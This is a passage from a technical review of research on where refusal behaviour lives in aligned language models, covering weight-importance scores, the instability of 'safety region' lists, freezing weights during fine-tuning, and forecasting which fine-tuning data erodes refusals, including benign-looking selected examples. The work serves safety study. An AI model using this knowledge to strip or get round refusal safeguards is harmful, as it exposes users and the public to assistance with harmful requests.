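Setting A to zero does by far the most damage, but A had nearly all of its value before alignment. Undoing alignment's change to A does the least damage, because A moved by only 0.1. So refusals depend most on weight A, but of the changes alignment training made, they depend most on the change to B.

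One of the two later updates does 92% of its damage through B, and the other, which moves A by 0.3, does 96% through A. If the other weights moved as before, freezing A would prevent almost all the damage from the second update but less than 1% of the damage from the first. Freezing B would prevent most of the damage from the first update but little from the second. No fixed ranking of the aligned model's weights is right for both updates, because the damage depends on how far each weight will move as well as on its curvature.

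Gradient scores have the same problem. At a minimum the average slope is zero for every weight, so a gradient score can distinguish the three only if it takes absolute values on single examples, as SNIP does. If the typical slope on one example is √h, as it is when curvature equals the average squared slope, the SNIP scores are about 6.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.6 for C, which ranks the weights in the same order as zeroing does.

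Qi, Wu and colleagues point out that every score based on slopes assumes something about how far each weight will move. The plain slope assumes that all weights move equally far, and SNIP assumes that each moves in proportion to its size. ESI uses the spread of the weights, which may be a better guess, but it too is fixed before anyone chooses the new task.

There is also a reason to expect curvature and update magnitude to disagree. Suppose a new task pulls on all three weights with a slope of 0.5, and its loss has the same curvatures as the loss on refusals. Training settles where the pull and the curvature balance, at a distance of 0.5/h. A moves by 0.05, C by 0.125 and B by 1.0, so the weight with the lowest curvature moves furthest. About 85% of the damage to refusals then comes through B, which Fisher information ranks last. Early in the same run, though, all three weights have moved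 about equally far, and most of the damage comes through A. The right ranking can therefore change during a single run. (Two real tasks would rarely have the same curvatures, and a short run may stop long before it reaches the balance.)

### From scores to lists

In a real model, the rule for turning scores into a list of weights can create further disagreement, so two researchers with identical gradients could end up with quite different lists. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) points out that gradient sizes differ greatly between the layers of a transformer, so weights chosen from a single ranking of the whole model come mainly from the layers with large gradients. The paper therefore rescales the scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1 before choosing. As with Wei and colleagues' row-by-row selection, the resulting even spread across layers is partly a product of the method.

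Even if two scores picked the same weights, those might not be the weights that matter. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) looked for weights whose removal severely damages a model's general performance. Many of them did not stand out by the weight's own magnitude or by its gradient alone, and the paper found them with a score that combines the two. It did not study weight deltas or refusals.

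### Layers that change and layers the model needs

In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) compared ablation with update magnitude as ways to rank whole layers in 17 real models. For ablation, they bypassed one layer at a time and measured how much the loss on a task rose. For update magnitude, they fine-tuned the model on the same task with LoRA and took the norm of each layer's weight change.

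They compared the two rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The figures below are averages over ten tasks, including coding, math and reading comprehension. The last column is from a control that repeated the fine-tuning without LoRA, training every weight.

| Model | Ablation and LoRA update | Ablation and full fine-tuning update |
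|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.74 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.48 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.62 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | +0.01 | not tested |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.47 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.07 | not tested |
| Mamba, 130M to 2.8B | +0.22 to +0.28 | +0.11 to +0.41 (three of four sizes) |

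In every transformer with up to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning tended to make the smallest changes to the layers the model depended on most. The tendency was moderate, with an average correlation of −0.39, and it nearly vanished in Qwen3 14B under LoRA. In the two largest transformers, how much the model depended on a layer was unrelated to how much fine-tuning changed it.

LoRA probably did not cause the negative correlations, since the sign stayed the same in all 13 models that Abbes and colleagues retrained with full fine-tuning. Dividing each layer's change by the norm of its weights made no difference either. But in larger Qwen models, LoRA and full fine-tuning differed more in which layers they changed most, with the correlation falling from 0.96 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.39 at 14 billion. The two largest transformers were not retrained with full fine-tuning, so LoRA could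 still have affected their results.

Mamba models replace attention with a running state that carries information from token to token. Their positive correlations show that the two scores can agree, although a related model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, had a correlation of −0.02. Zamba2, which combines attention and Mamba layers, had a correlation of +0.05, but the two scores differed on its nine attention blocks. These blocks make up 17% of the layers and received 36% of the LoRA update, but accounted for only 10% of the loss increase from ablation.

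In transformers, the disagreement is mostly about depth. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B typically changed the last eight of its 32 layers most, while ablation typically picked out the first three and a few scattered later ones. On average, bypassing the first layer accounted for 62% of the total loss increase across all layers. Leaving that layer out only moved the average correlation for models up to 14B from −0.39 to −0.35, so it doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

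Abbes and colleagues explain the pattern with an argument like the one about three weights pulled by a new task. Later layers all build on what the early ones produce, so removing an early layer disrupts everything after it. A late layer can change the output directly with less disturbance, which makes it an easier place to learn something new. In Qwen3 32B, fine-tuning also changed a group of early layers, which could explain why the negative correlation disappeared. That explanation is less convincing for Llama-3.1 70B, where the largest changes were still mostly in the last layers.

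A developer would usually care about the top of each ranking, where the two scores look closer to unrelated than to opposite. In a separate test on Llama-3.1 8B, the six highest layers by ablation and the six highest by update magnitude overlapped by 15% for attention alone, 17% for MLPs alone and 27% for whole layers. Two random sets of six out of 32 layers would overlap by about 19% on average. The same test gave a slightly positive correlation for the MLPs of Qwen3 8B (+0.15), so the negative relationship doesn't hold for every part of every model.

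Gradient scores agreed more with ablation than with update magnitude. In transformers, the average size of a layer's gradient had a correlation of +0.47 with ablation and −0.66 with update magnitude, so layers with larger gradients tended to be ones the model needed but fine-tuning changed little. This score is simpler than SNIP, and it varied little between layers, so its ranking rests on small differences. Fisher information behaved similarly in the two small transformers that the researchers show in detail, but this adds little independent support because their Fisher score is the average squared size of the same gradient.

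The choice of score also affected which layers looked best to fine-tune. Abbes and colleagues trained LoRA on only the top-ranked layers or only the bottom-ranked ones and compared the results. On LongBench, a test with long documents, the top layers by update magnitude did better in nine of ten transformers, while the top layers by ablation did better in only two. On SQuAD, a reading test, the figures were three and nine. Most of these differences in performance were small. (They also used the rankings to study forgetting, which bears on forecasting damage.)

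The researchers measured losses on ordinary tasks, not alignment. They also ablated each model before fine-tuning it, so the ablation could not show whether the newly learned skill depended on the layers that changed. A matching experiment for refusals would rank an aligned model's layers by their alignment delta and by how much bypassing each layer weakens refusals. The result might be similar. Zhao and colleagues found that refusals depend on neurons in early attention blocks, and Guo and colleagues found that late computation mattered most when harmless training weakened refusals.

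A correlation between layers is also weak evidence about single weights. Even if the model depends less on the layers that changed more, the weights that changed most within each layer could still be the ones it depends on most.

### One score, ten sets of harmful requests

Before comparing two scores, it helps to know how consistently one score picks the same weights when computed on different data. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this for several methods of finding safety regions. They argue that a meaningful safety region should meet three conditions: changing it should affect safety, the change should leave other abilities intact, and different sets of harmful requests should lead to the same region. Earlier studies had tested the first two but mostly neglected the third.

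For each method, Li and colleagues used the original study's set of harmful requests and drew nine more sets of the same size from a public safety dataset. Each set had 128 requests for SNIP and Wanda and 200 for the neuron method of Zhao and colleagues. Each method therefore produced ten lists of weights or neurons for the same model.

They compared the lists by intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights on every list divided by the number on at least one. For two lists, this is the Jaccard index. If two lists of 100 weights share 60, together they contain 140 different weights, and the IoU is 60/140, or about 0.43.

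They also made a utility list from ordinary instructions, using the same method, and removed its members from each safety list. The ranges below cover three or four models per method and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs:

| Method | What it selects | IoU of ten lists | IoU after removing the utility list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
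| Zhao and colleagues' score | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries of LoRA matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Wanda's lists were the most stable, but this doesn't mean that Wanda is best at finding safety weights. One factor in its score, the size of the weight, is the same for every dataset. Update magnitude uses no prompts, so it always produces the same list for a given pair of models and would score a perfect 1 for stability even if it selected the wrong weights.

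The drop after removing the utility list suggests that much of the agreement came from weights the model uses for all kinds of text. Suppose 40 of the 60 shared weights in the earlier example are also on the utility list, and no others are. Removing them leaves 20 shared weights out of 100 across both lists, so the IoU falls from 0.43 to 0.20. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU for the top 1% of SNIP scores fell from 0.29 to 0.18 when Li and colleagues removed the top 2% for utility. A developer would most want to identify the remaining weights, because they appear to matter for refusals in particular.

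### How low is a ten-way overlap of 0.2?

These figures are far above chance. If ten lists each contained a random 1% of a model's weights, their expected IoU would be about 10⁻¹⁹. For lists of 9%, the largest that Li and colleagues used for SNIP and Wanda, it would be less than one in ten billion. But large weights and weights with large inputs tend to score high on any text, so even lists made from unrelated texts would tend to overlap more than random ones. The overlap that remains after removing the utility list is better evidence that the safety lists have something specific in common.

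The measure is also strict, because a weight that appears on nine lists but narrowly misses the tenth counts toward the union and not the intersection. Suppose there is a core of 100 safety weights, and each list contains a random 90 of them plus 10 outsiders that appear on no other list. Any two lists share about 81 weights, for an IoU of 0.68. All ten lists share only about 35 weights, and their union contains 200, so the ten-way IoU is 0.17. This is within the range that Li and colleagues found after removing the utility list, even though every list in the example is 90% correct.

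The example shows only that a low ten-way IoU doesn't rule out a real core. In practice, errors are unlikely to be random. A harmful request about drugs may involve different weights from one about hacking, and weights just below the cutoff on one dataset may be just above it on another. Larger lists were more stable in the study, as we would expect if many weights are close to the cutoff. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU rose from 0.29 for the top 1% to 0.42 for the top 9%.

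Li and colleagues also checked whether the overlap levels off as they add datasets. For Zhao and colleagues' neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the result depended on the order. When the original study's requests came first and the nine new sets followed, the overlap seemed to level off, with the last set lowering the IoU by only 3.3%. When the original requests came last, adding them lowered the IoU by 23.7%. The nine new sets came from one source and had nearly identical meanings on average, so the apparent convergence is little evidence that the overlap would level off for requests from other sources.

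The lists of neurons differed even when the requests came from the same source. The final IoU was 0.19, so it must have been about 0.25 just before the researchers added the original requests. This means that nine samples of similar requests from one source shared only about a quarter of their combined neurons. Some of that variation may come from using just 200 requests at a time, and larger samples might give more consistent lists.

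Lists also differed between kinds of harm. Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered one category, such as drugs or violence, and compared the categories in pairs. For SNIP and Wanda, the more similar two categories were in meaning, the more similar their lists were, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations are rough because five categories make only ten pairs. For the neuron method, with twelve categories, the correlations were 0.12 to 0.28.

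### Results for LoRA weights and whole layers

NLSR is the method in the study closest to update magnitude. It trains a LoRA addition for safety, strengthens and simplifies it, and selects the 20% of entries in each LoRA matrix with the largest values. Its low overlap, especially the 0.01 for Mistral 7B, might seem to count against update magnitude in general.

But LoRA matrices are hard to compare entry by entry. If we double one column of B and halve the matching row of A, the product BA and the model stay the same, but different entries of B and A may now be the largest. Two training runs could therefore produce similar weight deltas but NLSR lists with little in common. Comparing the products would be a fairer test of whether safety training changes the same weights each time.

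The results for whole layers were mixed. The SafeLayer method first finds the depth at which a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests begin to separate. Li and colleagues found much the same pattern with all ten datasets. The method then chooses an exact block of layers to protect by scaling their weights and counting how many harmless requests the model wrongly refuses. The researchers could not reproduce this step, and the result varied with the test set. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for instance, the block could end at layer 13, 16 or 28.

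### A more stable set of neurons

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement in *NeST*. They recorded the activations of MLP neurons on harmful and harmless prompts, then trained a linear classifier in each layer to tell the two apart. They counted neurons with unusually large positive weights in the classifier as safety neurons. In ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the lists of safety neurons from two different sets of harmful prompts had an average IoU of 0.90. Lists from the same prompts but different random seeds for the classifier had an average of 0.77.

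These figures come from comparing two lists, so they can't be compared directly with the ten-way figures. In the example with a core of safety weights, a two-way IoU of 0.77 corresponds to a ten-way IoU of about 0.3, and 0.90 to about 0.6. The results of Behrouzi and colleagues therefore conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they appear to.

Some real difference probably remains, and the design of the method may explain it. The classifier compares harmful with harmless prompts, which should exclude many neurons that respond to all text. Behrouzi and colleagues also used the same harmless prompts for both lists, which would make the lists more alike. The method finds neurons that signal a harmful prompt, and these may be a more stable group than the weights that turn that signal into a refusal. Wei and colleagues found that the attention heads good at detecting harm were not the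 best ones to remove for weakening refusals, so a stable list of detectors may not show which weights produce refusals.

### Lists can differ and still be useful

Li and colleagues caution that their results concern the consistency of these methods and do not refute earlier evidence that the selected weights affect safety. They suggest several possible reasons for the instability: safety may be spread widely over the model and depend on the request, a safety region may exist without a sharp boundary, or other neurons may take over when a developer freezes the listed ones.

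Lists that disagree can still be useful, because different sets of weights can have the same effect. DARE worked with different random samples of a delta. Similarly, two lists of safety weights might have few weights in common, yet removing the weights on either list might stop refusals. IoU can't detect this because it only measures how much the lists overlap. A more direct test would be to select weights using one set of requests, perturb those weights, and check whether the model still refuses requests from another set.

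In their noise test for ESI, Qi, Wu and colleagues similarly measured safety on WildJailbreak as well as HarmBench. WildJailbreak contains prompts written to get around safety training. In Llama-3-8B, noise on the top 1% of ESI weights raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 30.5% to 67.5%, while noise on a random 1% raised it only to 31.6%. The weights they found with one dataset affected safety on others, but this doesn't show whether another dataset would have produced the same list.

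Li and colleagues compared each method only with itself, so their study doesn't show how much SNIP's list overlaps with Wanda's, or how much either overlaps with the weights that alignment training changed most. If SNIP's top 1% of weights only partly overlap from one dataset to the next, a fixed list based on the alignment delta can't closely match all of SNIP's lists. A low overlap with the delta would therefore count against update magnitude only if it were clearly lower than the overlap among SNIP's own lists.

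## Freezing the marked weights during later fine-tuning

Even an unstable list of safety weights would be useful if freezing those weights kept a model safe. Several groups have tested this by scoring an aligned model's weights, freezing the ones with the highest scores, fine-tuning the rest on new data, and checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Some report that freezing works and others that it fails, but they ran quite different versions of the test.

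A convincing test compares freezing the marked weights with freezing the same number of weights chosen at random, because freezing any weights makes the update smaller. Suppose each weight adds ½hΔ² to the loss on refusals, as in the three-weight example. If a developer freezes a random two-thirds of the weights and the others move as far as before, the added loss falls by about two-thirds on average, even though the frozen weights were chosen without regard to safety.

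The two models also need to learn the new task equally well, because a model that learns nothing keeps all its refusals. Researchers need to try several amounts of data, since freezing the weights may preserve refusals after ten examples but not after a hundred.

### Freezing two-thirds of a model

Wei and colleagues reported the best-known negative result. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples from Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table gives the attack success rates, based on phrase matching and the same 100 AdvBench requests as in their other experiments:

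| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With ten fine-tuning examples, freezing 67% of the weights more than halved the attack success rate (ASR). With 100 examples, it lowered the ASR by only five points, or five requests, which could be due to chance.

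The frozen shares are all multiples of 9.61%, and the attention and MLP matrices hold about 96.1% of the model's weights. This suggests that Wei and colleagues froze the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the weights in those matrices. If they ranked the weights by SNIP, as in their removal experiments, the top 10% would include all of the 2.41% whose removal had raised the ASR to 92%, because that set came from the top 5%. Freezing weights that the model needed for refusal would then have given it no measurable protection.

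Wei and colleagues don't report a comparison with freezing random weights or a score on the new task, so the model may have stayed safer with ten examples just because fewer of its weights moved. The failure with 100 examples is more informative. Even with 67% of the weights frozen, changes to the remaining 2.2 billion or so were enough to remove nearly all the refusals.

### Training only the least sensitive weights

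Qi, Wu and colleagues got the opposite result with a method called Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA). It ranks weights by Expected Safety Impact (ESI), their estimate of how much changing a weight would affect the safety of a model's answers. SPA trains only the 10% with the lowest scores and freezes the rest.

Qi, Wu and colleagues tested SPA on aligned versions of Llama-3-8B and of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on news classification, medical question answering and grade-school math. Each run lasted 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, with one pass through 4,000 examples or, for the medical questions, two passes through 2,000. As a control, they trained a random 10% of the weights. They also tested RSN-Tune, which is based on the safety neurons of Zhao and colleagues, with the same number of trainable weights.

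The table shows how many percentage points the ASR rose, as a range over the nine combinations of model and task:

| Weights trained | Rise on HarmBench | Rise on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 8.8–11.4 | 15.3–17.8 |
| RSN-Tune | 7.7–9.9 | 13.6–15.6 |
| Lowest 10% by ESI (SPA) | 0.1–1.1 | 1.7–2.0 |

The paper's abstract figure for the loss of safety, "within 1%", is roughly right for HarmBench but not for WildJailbreak, the harder test. The advantage over freezing random weights is still large, and it didn't come from learning less of the new task, since SPA scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher on that task than the random control in all nine cases.

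This is the best-controlled positive result, but it doesn't show that a small set of weights needs protecting, because when 90% of a model is frozen, we can't tell which of the frozen weights mattered. Freezing only the top 1% by ESI and training the other 99% would test whether that 1% carries the risk.

SPA should also work well at first, almost by construction, because ESI is low where the slope of safety is close to zero (or where the weights in a group vary little). Small changes to low-scoring weights should therefore hardly affect safety. Larger changes might affect it more, especially if training drifts toward sensitive directions as Springer and colleagues describe. Runs much longer than 1,000 steps would show whether the protection lasts.

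### Freezing neurons and other units

The evidence for freezing safety neurons is less direct than it seems. Li, Su and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues for the finding that freezing these neurons during fine-tuning preserves safety. But Qi, Wu and colleagues describe RSN-Tune as training the safety neurons that general tasks don't need and freezing everything else. This is nearly the opposite of freezing the safety neurons, so RSN-Tune's weak results in the table don't count against freezing them.

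Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, tested freezing larger components, which they call units. They argue that safety alignment mainly teaches a model whether to fulfill or refuse a request, and that a few components are enough for this. They sorted units by whether they matter for safety, usefulness, both or neither, and froze selected units while fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly. Most runs froze about 7.5% of the units, but a stronger setting for Llama-2 froze about 72%.

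Li and Kim measured safety on AdvBench and on HEx-PHI, the set of harmful requests that Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote. They doubled the number of passes through the data for the frozen models so that their training loss matched the unfrozen models'. This makes it unlikely that the frozen models stayed safer only because they had learned less. However, Li and Kim did not freeze random units for comparison or give a learning rate for these runs.

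Freezing the marked weights reduced the damage but did not prevent it. After training on Dolly, Llama-3 had an ASR of 51% with freezing and 61% without it. The first 12 blocks were also frozen, so the ten-point drop could easily be due to the smaller number of trainable weights.

### Safety layers and the attempt to find them again

A much coarser approach is to freeze whole layers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, identified a block of consecutive middle layers in each of four models: layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. Each block made up between about a sixth and a third of the model's layers. They froze these layers and fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions or on data containing a backdoor. This largely preserved refusals, whereas full fine-tuning destroyed them.

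Their method, SafeLayer, starts from the rough range of layers where activations for harmful and harmless requests begin to separate. A second stage looks for the exact boundaries, using 731 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. It multiplies the weights in a candidate block by a constant and counts how many of these questions the model refuses. If the constant is above 1, adding a safety layer to the block should increase the number of refusals, and adding any other layer should reduce it. The number should therefore peak when the block ends at the last safety layer. (With a constant below 1, it should reach a minimum instead.)

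Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce this second stage. The original code for classifying answers as refusals was not available, so they used both keyword matching and GPT-4. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4 agreed closely with a human rater. Neither method reproduced the original number of refusals for Llama-2, even before any scaling. With Phi-3, the minimum seemed to fall at the last layer instead of layer 15.

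They then tried two more sets of harmless questions. Llama-2's refusals peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, which conflicts with the idea of a single block. Phi-3 had no clear minimum on either new set. The exact boundaries therefore seem to depend on the questions and on how researchers count refusals.

This replication tested how to find the layers but did not test the effect of freezing them. Freezing them could work even if the boundaries were somewhat arbitrary, but justifying the choice of those layers would require comparing the result with freezing an equal number of layers elsewhere in the model.

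In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same four models on harmful examples while freezing the published blocks. Refusals survived no better than when they froze the same number of layers elsewhere. In six other models, they froze every layer up to the depth where copying in activations from the aligned model could restore refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, explicit refusals had almost disappeared from all six.

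Harmful examples are a much more demanding test than the ordinary and backdoor data that Li, Yao and colleagues used, so both results could be right. In the models that Lee, Lee and colleagues tested, freezing did help when there were few harmful examples. It could therefore protect a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but it could not stop someone who can choose how many to include.

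### Why the results conflict

The strength of the fine-tuning seems to explain much of the disagreement. In Qi, Wu and colleagues' experiments, training random weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench by about 10 points, so SPA had only modest damage to prevent. Wei and colleagues' unfrozen model reached an ASR of 94%. Their freezing method also worked better when the damage was milder, as did the one Lee, Lee and colleagues tested.

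The number of examples is a poor measure of strength, though. Wei and colleagues' model lost about half its refusals after ten examples, while Qi, Wu and colleagues' models lost far fewer after 4,000. The content of the data may matter, since Alpaca teaches a model to carry out all kinds of instructions, which conflicts more directly with refusal than sorting news articles does.

Training settings probably matter too. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama-2 model on the whole of Alpaca, it gave maximally harmful answers to only 16.1% of requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, but a jump to 94% after 100 examples suggests that Wei and colleagues trained the model harder on each example. They don't state the learning rate, so it's difficult to separate the effect of the data from that of the settings.

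The safety tests are also biased in opposite directions. Qi, Wu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request, so a model that had begun to give partial help would still have looked safe. Wei and colleagues used phrase matching, which can count a harmless answer as unsafe.

Lee, Lee and colleagues found that this choice could determine whether freezing appeared to fail or partly work in the same experiment. Freezing the lower layers did almost nothing to preserve explicit refusals but reduced the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe. Many of the answers no longer refused the request but were still rated safe, often because they included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere produced almost none of the reduction in unsafe ratings.

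It is less clear how much the choice of score matters. In Qi, Wu and colleagues' noise test, the weights selected by ESI were more sensitive than those selected by SNIP, which might give SPA an advantage. But SPA also freezes 90% of the weights, while Wei and colleagues froze at most 67%. A direct comparison would use SPA's data and settings but train only the 10% of weights with the lowest SNIP scores. None of these studies froze the weights with the largest alignment delta, so we don't know whether choosing weights by update magnitude would work better or worse than choosing them at random.

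SPA's success is unlikely to come from learning less, given its scores on the new tasks. But it may still have changed the weights less than another method with the same scores, and a smaller update may do less damage. Future experiments could report the norm of the update alongside the task score.

### Routes around the frozen weights

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism, an idea they take from Lee, Bai and colleagues' work on toxicity in GPT-2. If they are right, even freezing every weight that produces refusals would not be enough to preserve the refusals.

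A toy model shows two ways a freeze can fail. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request when its refusal score is higher than its compliance score. The refusal score is u × v, where u detects harm and v passes the signal on. At first u = 2 and v = 1.5, so the refusal score is 3. The compliance score is a separate weight, c = 1, so the model refuses.

If a developer freezes only u, fine-tuning can lower v to 0.4, which reduces the refusal score to 0.8, and the model complies. The freeze missed part of the original mechanism. If the developer freezes both u and v, the refusal score stays at 3, but fine-tuning can still make the model comply by raising c to 4, which overrides the original mechanism while leaving it intact.

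Guo and colleagues found something like the second case in a model with no frozen weights. Its refusal scores were still rising, but its compliance scores overtook them. Preserving the computation that produced the refusal scores would not have been enough to make that model refuse.

Lee, Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They froze all the lower layers, so those layers processed a prompt exactly as in the aligned model, but the refusals still disappeared. Changes in the upper layers were therefore enough to remove the refusals. They also copied activations from the aligned model into the damaged one, and found that the depth at which this restored refusals had moved above the frozen layers.

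Patching could work only if that shift happened. Activations in the frozen layers already matched the aligned model's when both models were given the same text, so copying them could change nothing. The patching results confirm that the damage is in the later layers, but they don't show whether training built a new route there or weakened the later part of the old one. In the toy model, lowering v and raising c would both look like damage above a frozen u.

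Wei and colleagues' result has the same ambiguity. The weights they froze probably included some that were necessary for refusing, but lower-scoring weights may also have contributed. Fine-tuning could have weakened refusal by changing those lower-scoring weights, without creating a new mechanism.

One could test for rerouting by comparing two models fine-tuned on the same data. The first would train with no frozen weights, and its listed weights would then be restored to their aligned values. The second would train with those weights frozen from the start. The listed weights would end up identical in both models, so any difference in refusals would come from how the other weights had adapted. If the restored model refused and the frozen one didn't, training with the freeze had probably suppressed refusals through the other weights.

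### What a successful freeze proves

If freezing a set of weights preserves refusals better than freezing random weights, and the model learns the new task equally well, then changes to that set contributed to the damage in the unfrozen run, but the set may not produce the refusals. In the toy model, if fine-tuning would normally raise c and leave u and v unchanged, freezing c would protect the refusals completely, even though c plays no part in detecting harm or producing the refusal score.

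The best weights to freeze may therefore be those that training on a new task can easily change to override refusals. In a real model, these could include late MLP weights that make compliant openings more likely. Ablating such weights in the aligned model might not affect refusals, or might even strengthen them, so the two tests could give opposite results for the same weights.

If freezing the marked weights fails to preserve a behavior, that is equally weak evidence that the behavior lies elsewhere, because changes to other weights can remove a behavior even when the weights it depends on stay fixed. Wei and colleagues' removal experiment showed that Llama-2 needed a small set of weights to refuse, and their freezing experiment doesn't contradict that.

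The result also depends on the new data. If freezing works during fine-tuning on news classification, it shows which weight changes were harmful in that run. Another task may damage the behavior by changing different weights, as in the three-weight example.

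## Forecasting which fine-tuning runs will damage the behavior

Freezing seems to work better when the training does less damage, so it would help to know in advance which runs are likely to be damaging. A developer could then drop part of the data, freeze more of the model, or plan to repeat the safety training afterwards.

A forecast can use only what exists before training: the aligned model, the new data, and the gradients the data produces in that model. Scores that need the later delta, W₂ − W₁, can only diagnose damage after the run is over. By then the developer has already paid for the training and can test the new model directly by sending it a few hundred harmful requests and counting the refusals. A diagnosis from the weights can still help explain the damage, or reveal a change that nobody thought to test for, as Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor does with backdoors.

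Forecasts matter most for data that looks harmless, since an ordinary content filter can catch openly harmful examples.

### An overlap score for the finished delta

Springer and colleagues turned their Fisher theory of damage into an overlap score. They take the finished change in each weight matrix and compress it to 4,096 numbers, using the same random projection as for their Fisher matrix. The score is

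overlap = dᵀFd

where d is the compressed change and F is the Fisher matrix computed from 100 safe answers. Apart from the factor of ½ and the compression, this is the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ. A high score means that training moved the weights a long way in directions that affect safe answers.

Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B were each fine-tuned on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The "Alpaca, selected" dataset contains 100 ordinary-looking examples that an earlier study picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data.

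| Dataset | Qwen, full fine-tuning | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full fine-tuning | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Grade-school math | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
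| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score roughly separated the harmful runs from the harmless ones. The two bad-advice datasets scored about as high as the openly harmful one, and the three ordinary datasets scored substantially lower. This grouping matches the damage well in Llama but less well in Qwen, because the math data scored low yet did nearly as much harm as the selected Alpaca examples.

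The selected Alpaca examples were the clear exception. They raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples, but their overlap was similar to that of the ordinary datasets. Developers would most want a warning about this kind of data. The earlier gradient method had used a different model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, to identify these examples as risky before any training.

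Under LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes a Fisher matrix from the original model less reliable. They also suggest that the score may miss second-order effects.

The random projection could also be a problem. Compressing two vectors to 4,096 numbers typically changes their cosine similarity by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The cosine between weight changes in large models is often much closer to zero than that. If the true cosine between an update and the gradients of safe answers is 0.001, the cosine after compression is mostly noise, and the overlap score mainly reflects the size of the update. Springer and colleagues mention projection noise as a possible reason for the Alpaca exception. They did not test whether update size alone would have separated the datasets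 equally well, so it's unclear how much the Fisher matrix contributed.

They say the score can assess risk before fine-tuning, using only the dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. But their formula includes the weight change, which is known only after training. Using the first gradient step instead would give a forecast, but their theory is about updates that avoid the sensitive directions at first and drift into them later. In such cases, the first step would make a dangerous run look safe. They propose estimating this drift before training, though they lacked the compute to do it themselves.

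### Update size against update direction

*MIXSD* (2026) offers a more quantitative test, although it measures the loss of general abilities, not of refusals. The researchers taught three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, new material that included facts about an invented world, made-up operations on numbers, and answers to factual questions. They then measured the average drop in accuracy on five tests of math, coding and general knowledge.

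They compared ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers with two methods that use text from the model itself. One of these, MIXSD, builds each training answer token by token, randomly switching between tokens the model writes after seeing the correct answer and tokens it writes without seeing it. The result contains the new fact but stays closer to the model's usual wording. In the other method, the model writes its own answers, and a copy of it that has seen the correct answer guides each token.

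Update size said little about how much a model would forget. The researchers measured it as the sum of squared weight changes and calculated its correlation with forgetting across 40 to 45 saved models of each size. They also calculated a Fisher alignment ratio:

R = (Σ FᵢΔᵢ² / Σ Δᵢ²) / (average Fᵢ)

Here Δᵢ is the change in a weight and Fᵢ is its diagonal Fisher score. The ratio R divides the average sensitivity along the update by the average over all weights. For example, if two weights have Fisher scores of 9 and 1, the average is 5. Updating only the first weight gives R = 1.8, updating only the second gives R = 0.2, and changing both equally gives R = 1. Doubling the whole update leaves R unchanged, so R depends on the update's direction but not its size.

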